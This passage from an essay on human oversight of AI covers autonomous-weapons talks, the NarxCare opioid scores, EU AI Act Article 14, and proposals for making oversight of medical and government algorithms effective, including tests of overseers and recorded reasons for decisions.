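Governments already read the new wording differently. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate said that the wording creates no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and doesn't require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Russia accepts that human control matters but wants each state to choose its form. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States also sought flexibility on human judgment. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair had asked delegates whether people can sometimes exercise judgment and control before the system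 selects a target. This is largely what Asaro and Roorda disagree about.

The treaty's members met in November to decide what to do with the experts' report. They agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument, but did not agree that it will be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts can recommend its legal form, including a binding protocol. Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the text says "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries favour binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel are among those opposed. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.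 At the end of 2026 there is therefore no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons, and there may be none before 2028.

### Patients and doctors who can't make themselves heard

Unlike the target of an attack, a patient can have a say in the decision, and she often knows things that her doctor needs. In *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026) apply tracking to medicine, arguing that a medical system should respond to the reasons of both clinicians and patients. It can't do so if those people never get to state their reasons, or if nobody believes them. So they argue that control requires epistemic justice, meaning that people can contribute what they know and receive the credibility they deserve. A doctor who plays down a woman's pain because he thinks women exaggerate treats her unjustly in this sense.

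Their main case is NarxCare, software that scores American patients' risk of misusing opioids. Doctors and pharmacists see the score when deciding whether to supply strong painkillers. Its calculation isn't fully public, but the inputs reportedly include a criminal record, past sexual assault and long journeys to a doctor or pharmacy. Long journeys are meant to identify people who go from doctor to doctor for drugs, but people in the countryside travel far for any treatment. In one study, 20% of the patients flagged for apparently going from doctor to doctor had cancer.

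One woman with endometriosis, a painful disease of the tissue around the womb, had to leave hospital because of her high score, without a chance to explain herself. It later turned out that medicine for her pet, listed in her record, had raised the score. Tracking failed because the hospital made its decision without asking her, and she knew the fact that should have changed it.

Pozzi and Santoni de Sio describe three ways this can happen. Staff may treat a patient as a source of data, such as scans and blood tests, and ignore what she says. A patient who has been repeatedly disbelieved may lose confidence in her ability to describe her illness. Or she may be able to describe it but keep quiet because she expects the doctor to believe the computer. In the last two cases, the doctor may not notice that anything is missing, since the patient does not object.

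Clinicians also have trouble making themselves heard. They are officially free to overrule a NarxCare score, but a doctor who prescribes opioids to a patient with a high score may face legal action and even lose her licence. Better habits might help the tired emergency doctor who accepts a flag at four in the morning, but a doctor who follows NarxCare may have looked carefully, concluded that the score is wrong, and followed it anyway to protect herself. A better explanation of the score would change nothing, because she already understands enough to reject it.

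The paper is also stricter than the 2018 account about who must be in control. It holds that doctors in particular must have control and responsibility. Tracing responsibility to some distant person, such as the lawmakers behind the rules on opioids, isn't enough, because they can't answer for what happens between a doctor and her patient.

The evidence is uneven. The pet story is a single case, and the idea that NarxCare makes patients censor themselves is offered as plausible, not as a measured effect. A critic could add that such scores exist because some patients do lie to get opioids. But a doctor can give a patient the credibility she deserves without believing everything she says, and one who heard about the pet could have phoned the vet to check.

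How much it matters what the patient says also depends on the task. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio concede that it may matter little in radiology, where the data come from a scan. It mattered a great deal for Alice, the cancer patient, because only she could tell her doctor how much her granddaughter's birth meant to her.

### Machines that question the doctor

Pim Haselager and colleagues have proposed a tool they call a reflection machine. When a doctor has a decision in mind, the tool presents her with questions about it, facts that fit it badly or counterarguments. It doesn't make or explain recommendations. Their medical example is chronic lower back pain.

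Suppose a doctor using NarxCare is about to refuse the woman a painkiller. The tool could display a question: "Four of these prescriptions came from different addresses. Has the patient told you why?" The doctor would then have a reason to ask her about them and might learn about the pet. This could improve tracking, because the decision would take into account a fact that only the patient knows.

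Asking the doctor what would change her mind could also give some evidence of whether she understands what she is doing. If she writes "a letter from the patient's cancer clinic", she evidently has a view of her own, whereas if she writes "a lower score", she is leaving the decision to the software.

Reflection machines resemble the cognitive forcing functions that Buçinca and colleagues tested, which reduced overreliance but annoyed their users. By the tenth question of the day, doctors might type anything to dismiss it. Whoever designs the questions can also steer the answers. A machine that questions only decisions to prescribe will lead to more refusals, so a fair one would have to question refusals just as often. Questions also can't help a doctor who knows the right answer but is afraid to act on it.

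### Responsibility without the power to prevent harm

A demand for human control can harm the person who is supposed to exercise it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Similarly, an officer who had 20 seconds to review a target might absorb the blame for an attack and protect the commanders who gave him no more time.

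Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven have a good reply to this worry. Adding a name to a form doesn't satisfy their tracing condition, because the person has to understand the system. They warn that holding people legally responsible when they lack the right kind of control would be unfair and difficult for courts. In one of their examples, a pilot relies on an automatic system to avoid collisions. He has a duty to make sure beforehand that the cockpit will let him do what he ought to do. If he does this properly and the system fails because of a design mistake, responsibility passes back to the designers, who have a duty to build a system that a pilot can check without undue difficulty.

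But the reply is incomplete, because both requirements in the tracing condition are about what a person understands, and neither requires that she be able to stop anything. An officer could know exactly how often Lavender was wrong, fully expect to be blamed, and have no authority to slow the approvals down. The paper does say elsewhere that tracing is supposed to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent harm. It would be safer to write that into the condition itself. An account of effective oversight similarly lists power over the system separately from knowledge, self-control and suitable intentions.

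NarxCare shows that responsibility can also be misplaced in the other direction. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio observe that doctors stay "on the safe side" by following the score. A doctor who prescribes against it takes a personal risk, but one who refuses treatment because of it risks very little, even if the patient then suffers for months or buys drugs on the street. Liability, which is meant to make professionals careful, here rewards them for not using their judgement. A health authority that wanted doctors in control could protect those who record a good reason for overruling the score, and could investigate harmful refusals as seriously as harmful prescriptions.

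## What the EU AI Act asks an overseer to understand

Doctors who follow a NarxCare score against their own judgement understand enough to reject it, but they don't feel free to. A law on human oversight therefore has to deal with power as well as understanding, and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers both. The article applies to high-risk systems, which include software that scores people's creditworthiness or sorts job applicants, and many AI tools in regulated products such as medical devices.

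### Five abilities

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider has to supply the system in a way that enables the overseer to:

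- (a) properly understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults and unexpected performance;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias;
- (c) correctly interpret its output, for example with the help of interpretation tools;
- (d) decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

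Suppose a hospital appoints a radiologist to oversee a tool that marks head scans "bleed" or "no bleed" and drafts a report. For (a), she might have to know that the tool often misses small bleeds on images from the hospital's oldest scanner. For (c), she would have to know whether a score of 20% means that about 20 in 100 patients with that score have a bleed, or only that the score fell below the threshold for an alarm. Most of what she needs is track-record evidence, and she doesn't have to know how the network calculates the score.

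Awareness of automation bias is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because people can know about a bias and still have it. In the Pakistani trial, for example, flawed advice misled physicians despite their training. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, object that automation bias is only one of many psychological problems that may affect an overseer. They also note that the Act's list omits the system's inputs. A radiologist who doesn't know that the tool doesn't use the patient's notes might assume that it has taken the patient's blood thinners into account.

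The provider must enable the five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". This is reasonable, since a stop button makes sense on a factory robot but adds little to a tool whose reports a radiologist has to sign. However, Sterz and colleagues note that this wording leaves companies unsure which measures their systems need. Technical standards are supposed to reduce the uncertainty, but a company that follows them is only presumed to comply, so the courts will have to decide what counts as effective oversight.

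Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising people by their faces on camera. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate there under EU or national law, and a false match in these areas could lead to someone losing their freedom.

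### Who has to make sure that the overseer understands

Article 14 requires the provider to make it possible for the overseer to understand the system, but it doesn't require anyone to check that the overseer has understood. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. A hospital therefore can't choose an overseer just because that person is available, but the Act doesn't require the person it chooses to pass an exam.

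A separate duty to teach staff about AI became weaker in July 2026. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently "AI literate". Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they must take measures to support AI literacy but don't have to guarantee "any specific level" of it in any individual. According to the regulation, the old duty burdened smaller companies in particular. The Commission must now publish practical examples of how to meet the new duty.

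The same amendment postponed the high-risk duties, including Article 14, because the technical standards were late. The National Law Review gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The radiologist's tool would normally be a medical device, so its provider has until August 2028. The requirements could also change before then. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where the rules for such products already give equivalent protection, and it may limit Article 14 in those cases.

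Article 86 of the AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), gives people affected by a decision their own right to a clear and meaningful explanation from the deployer of the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision is based on the output of one of the Act's listed high-risk systems, has legal or similarly significant effects on them, and has harmed, they believe, their health, safety or fundamental rights.

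The right to an explanation in Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide one, so it adds most when a human really made the decision. In the credit cases, the GDPR right to an explanation depended on the decision being automated. Under Article 86, if a bank employee considered an application carefully and refused it, the customer could still ask what part the score played. But the article doesn't cover systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices, so a patient whom the hospital sent home after a wrong scan report would usually have to rely on other law.

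### Four conditions that can fail separately

Sterz and colleagues think Article 14's list is too loose to show whether oversight works. They start from its purpose, which is to reduce risk, and ask what a person needs in order to do that. They arrive at four conditions:

1. **Causal power.** She can change what the system does, or at least change its effects.
2. **Epistemic access.** She knows enough about the situation she has to decide on.
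3. **Self-control.** She can choose any of the available actions and carry it out.
4. **Fitting intentions.** She wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for other people's interests.

In the table, the tool marks a scan "no bleed" although there is a small bleed. Each row describes a night on which the radiologist meets only three of the four conditions, and in every row the patient goes home with the bleed.

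| What is missing | What happens | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She sees the bleed and rejects the report, but the software had already sent it and the patient has left | Holding each report until she signs it |
| Epistemic access | The screen shows only images that the tool selected, and the bleed is on another one. She doesn't know that the tool leaves any out | Showing her the whole scan |
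| Self-control | She decides to look again because the scan came from the old scanner, but after 14 hours on duty she falls asleep | Shorter shifts |
| Fitting intentions | She suspects a bleed, but a correction means ten minutes of paperwork and the hospital rewards speed, so she signs | Easier corrections and no target for speed |

The hospital could truthfully say on all four nights that a radiologist was overseeing the tool, but more understanding would have helped on only one of them. Even on that night, a coloured region on the selected images wouldn't have shown that another image was missing. In practice the conditions often fail together, since an exhausted radiologist also notices less.

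Parts (a) and (c) of Article 14's list correspond to epistemic access, and (d) and (e) to causal power and self-control. Sterz and colleagues find little in the Act about intentions, because the law regulates what people do, although heavy fines give companies a reason to take oversight seriously. This leaves a gap, since the radiologist who signs to save time could have every ability on the list without using them.

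The paper also argues that anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk. This protects the radiologist who couldn't recall the report from unfair blame. But it seems too lenient towards someone who never opened the manual, because she wouldn't count as responsible if she lacked the knowledge. The tracing condition for meaningful human control handles her case better because it also covers people who were in a position to understand.

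### Whether "enough" means anything

The second condition, which Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, is that the overseer knows enough about her decision situation. In particular, she must be able to recognise a risk and know an action that would avert it. This usually takes some idea of what the system is doing, how she can intervene and what would happen if she did. It can also take social knowledge. For example, someone overseeing a hiring tool may need to know why many mothers have gaps in their CVs.

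The overseer can be unsure or even ignorant about some things, as long as she knows enough to achieve her objectives.

That sounds circular, because whether the radiologist knew enough depends only on whether she catches the bleed. A hospital couldn't use it to decide, before she starts work, whether she is ready.

Still, the definition isn't empty, because it separates knowing enough from succeeding. The radiologist who saw the bleed after the report had gone out knew enough but failed. One who rejected reports at random would not know enough, but she would occasionally save a patient. The definition also indicates what kind of knowledge matters. A radiologist doesn't need to understand the network's mathematics, but she does need to know how to recall a report. Without that, she would lack epistemic access even if she were an expert on the tool's mistakes.

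The definition doesn't specify how much an overseer must know. Sterz and colleagues defend this because a factory robot and a university admissions tool call for different levels of knowledge, and they leave open how much is enough in any particular setting. That is fair for a general definition, but a hospital has to decide how much is enough before it relies on an overseer.

The hospital could, for instance, give the radiologist 20 old scans on which the tool missed a bleed, mixed in with 100 that the tool read correctly. Working at her normal pace, she would have to catch at least 16 of the 20 missed bleeds and wrongly overrule the tool on no more than 2 of the 100. She would also have to show that she can recall a report within five minutes. (These thresholds are invented.) The hospital could then test the claim that she knows enough before any patient gets hurt.

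If she catches only nine, the hospital has to find out why. Gaube and colleagues say that successful monitoring requires the overseer to have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. The hospital could show her the missed scans again and ask her what happened. Perhaps the bleed wasn't on her screen, or she overlooked it, or she saw it and took it for calcium. The hospital could also test her at both ends of a shift. If she catches 17 at the start and nine at the end, she needs rest more than another training course.

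### Green's case against oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and technology scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. They follow bad advice and overrule good advice. In their summary of the evidence, Sterz and colleagues report that training and confidence scores have helped only inconsistently.

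Green also thinks these policies do harm by making flawed systems look legitimate. If critics show that an algorithm makes bad decisions about welfare benefits, the agency can answer that an official reviews every case. Even if the review catches almost nothing, it gives the agency a reason not to fix or drop the algorithm.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that organisations give operators an impossible task when they automate a job because the machine does it better, but still ask the operators to check the machine.

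Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show that people can oversee it in the way the agency proposes. The public would then review this case before the agency could adopt the system. For the radiologist's hospital, this would mean running something like the test with old scans before switching the tool on. If radiologists caught only 9 of 20 bleeds the tool had missed, the hospital couldn't present their review as a reliable safeguard. It might still use the tool if the tool missed so few bleeds that patients would be better off with it.

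A person who makes more mistakes than a machine may still catch some of the machine's, so Bainbridge's paradox doesn't show that oversight is always useless. Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which operators spotted errors made by automated systems. They also describe a design that makes the person's job easier. The system produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. It goes ahead if the set has only one answer, and otherwise a person chooses from the set. For some tasks, this led to more accurate decisions than letting the person choose any answer.

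So Green may be too pessimistic about what people can do, but his remedy doesn't depend on that, because if people can oversee a system, a test will show it. Article 14 requires systems that people can effectively oversee, but it doesn't mention testing this with the people who will oversee them.

### Designing for overseers who make mistakes

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, accepts much of this criticism but wants to improve oversight rather than abandon it. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) discusses twelve mistaken assumptions, including that a system will hand over control in unusual cases, that overseers know what they are supposed to do, and that they have the authority to do it.

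Several of its examples fit the four conditions. In Poland, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three groups between 2014 and 2019 to decide how much help they got. Advisers could officially override it, but they lacked causal power because they had too much work and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, an automated system matched people's tax and welfare records to claim money back from them. Staff had the causal power to question its debt notices but lacked the intentions. Management wanted volume, so many staff sent the notices out without a proper review.

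The EDPS also lists as mistaken the assumption that explanations improve oversight. It cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in writing. When the AI's recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation, clinicians chose significantly less accurately. The EDPS paper still recommends that systems explain their decisions. The two positions are compatible, because an explanation can show how a system normally works without showing that it can't handle the case at hand. But an overseer's main job is to catch such cases, so explanations seem a poor main safeguard.

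Other measures look more promising. Organisations should give overseers enough time, show them real failures during training, and make sure that nobody suffers for overriding the system. They should also keep overseers alert when errors are rare. Airport scanners do this with software that inserts images of fictional weapons into X-rays at unpredictable moments and immediately shows the screener whether she spotted them. A hospital could insert old scans in the same way to keep track of how much its radiologists catch, as long as none of those scans ended up in a real patient's record.

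The paper also suggests having two people check important decisions. How much this helps depends on whether they work independently. Suppose a radiologist overlooks 40% of the bleeds that the tool misses. If a colleague with the same rate reads the scans without knowing the first verdict, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will overlook only 16%. If the colleague sees that someone has already signed, and so overlooks 80% of what the first one overlooked, the figure is 32%. (The percentages are invented.)

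But better working conditions may not be enough if the organisation has other priorities. The EDPS describes a study by the EU's Joint Research Centre of 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. They were no more likely to follow an AI's fair recommendations than its unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

The legal scholar Johann Laux would therefore build distrust of overseers into institutions, as democracies do with politicians. In the EDPS's summary of his six principles, organisations should justify in writing why they use a system, limit how long anyone supervises it, have several people take part in decisions, and keep each body's powers narrow. People should be able to challenge decisions in court. Organisations should also disclose how oversight works, including how well it performs in tests.

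Laux's last principle would partly meet Green's demand for evidence. The others protect better against bias and self-interest than against ignorance. Replacing the hospital's auditor every two years makes it harder for her to grow friendly with the tool's manufacturer, but the hospital also loses her knowledge of the old scanner.

### Several people who each understand a part

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers to make the overseer's job more manageable. In real-time oversight, for example, a radiologist corrects a report on one patient. In systemic oversight, people look for patterns across many cases and change the system or the way staff use it. In compliance oversight, someone enforces legal and contractual duties, for example by requiring the developer to retrain the model.

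Suppose the tool misses six bleeds on images from the old scanner in one month. Six radiologists each catch and correct one, and to each of them it looks like an isolated mistake. A safety officer who receives all six reports can see that the images came from the same scanner, and the hospital can stop using the tool on images from it. Together, the officer and the radiologists understand the problem well enough to fix it, even if she never looked at the scans and they never saw the figures.

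This works only if the radiologists report what they correct. Otherwise the hospital's staff may know enough between them, but no single person knows enough to act. Dividing the job can also leave everyone expecting somebody else to act. Gaube and colleagues found this risk with just two official overseers when they applied their framework to hiring. The tracing condition is a useful check here, because it requires one person to both understand the system and accept responsibility for it. In a hospital, that person could be the head of radiology. She needs to know the tool's weaknesses and which staff are watching for which failures, but not every detail that her staff know.

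The framework's measure of oversight is how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, including any harm the overseers cause. Suppose 400 patients a year have a bleed, and the tool alone finds 380 of them. A radiologist catches 12 of the 20 that it misses, but she also wrongly overrules 3 of its 380 correct warnings. Undetected bleeds fall from 20 to 11. If she wrongly overruled 15 warnings, 23 bleeds would go undetected, and patients would be safer with the tool alone. She corrects 12 of the tool's mistakes in both cases, so counting only those corrections would not reveal the difference.

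Harm is harder to count than signatures, because the hospital has to find out what happened to patients it sent home and how the tool would have done without the overseer. But it can get a fair estimate by recording the tool's output and the overseer's verdict separately and following up a random sample of patients.

Even good oversight may get worse with time. Gaube and colleagues warn that people who rely on AI lose practice and may lose the expertise they need to oversee it. A radiologist who trained before the tool arrived has read thousands of scans unaided, but one who starts in 2030 may have read very few. To keep competent overseers, a hospital may have to set aside some scans for people to read without AI, even if using it would be faster.

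### Decisions that state what would overturn them

A signature on a report shows that somebody approved it, but not whether she would have approved anything put in front of her. In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, a paper about delegating work to AI agents, Lumbroso (2026) proposes that every consequential choice come with the condition under which it would have gone the other way, and that other people be able to test that condition. A rubber stamp has no such condition, because the person would have approved the report whatever it contained.

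The same idea applies to human overseers. A radiologist who writes "I agree with the AI" gives her colleagues nothing to check. She could instead write: "There is no bleed. The bright line is calcium, which was already there in March. If it isn't on the March scan, treat it as a bleed." Any colleague can open the March scan, and if the line isn't there, he knows that the report is wrong and that he should treat the line as a bleed.

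Lumbroso uses criminal sentencing in Virginia to show what happens without such records. Judges saw a checked box when a defendant's low risk score made him a candidate for an alternative to prison. They could follow or ignore the recommendation without giving reasons, and the state counted both as compliance with its guidelines. A 2024 study by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges gave Black defendants sentences 12–24% longer than those of white defendants with the same risk score. The pattern was visible only in the statistics, and nobody could go back and check why a judge had given a particular sentence. Lumbroso acknowledges that the study doesn't show that written reasons would have narrowed the gap.

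People and machines can both invent reasons for their choices, so the proposal includes a test. A second reader receives only the record and predicts whether a particular change to the case would reverse the choice. The tester then makes that change, runs the same AI model again and compares the result with the prediction. The test can't be fully repeated with a person, who will remember the case, but a hospital could show the radiologist a similar scan without the calcium in the earlier image and see whether her verdict changes.

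There is little evidence so far that keeping these records improves decisions. Lumbroso's main examples are self-reported software projects without a comparison, and the paper presents them only as illustrations. Writing the records also takes time. If each took two minutes, a radiologist with 100 reports a day would spend more than three hours on them. A hospital might therefore ask for them only when the radiologist and the tool disagree, and for a random sample of the rest.

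The condition can also cover only what the radiologist thought of. If the bleed is on an image the tool never showed her, she can write a sensible note about the calcium and a colleague can confirm it against the March scan, but the patient will still go home with a bleed.
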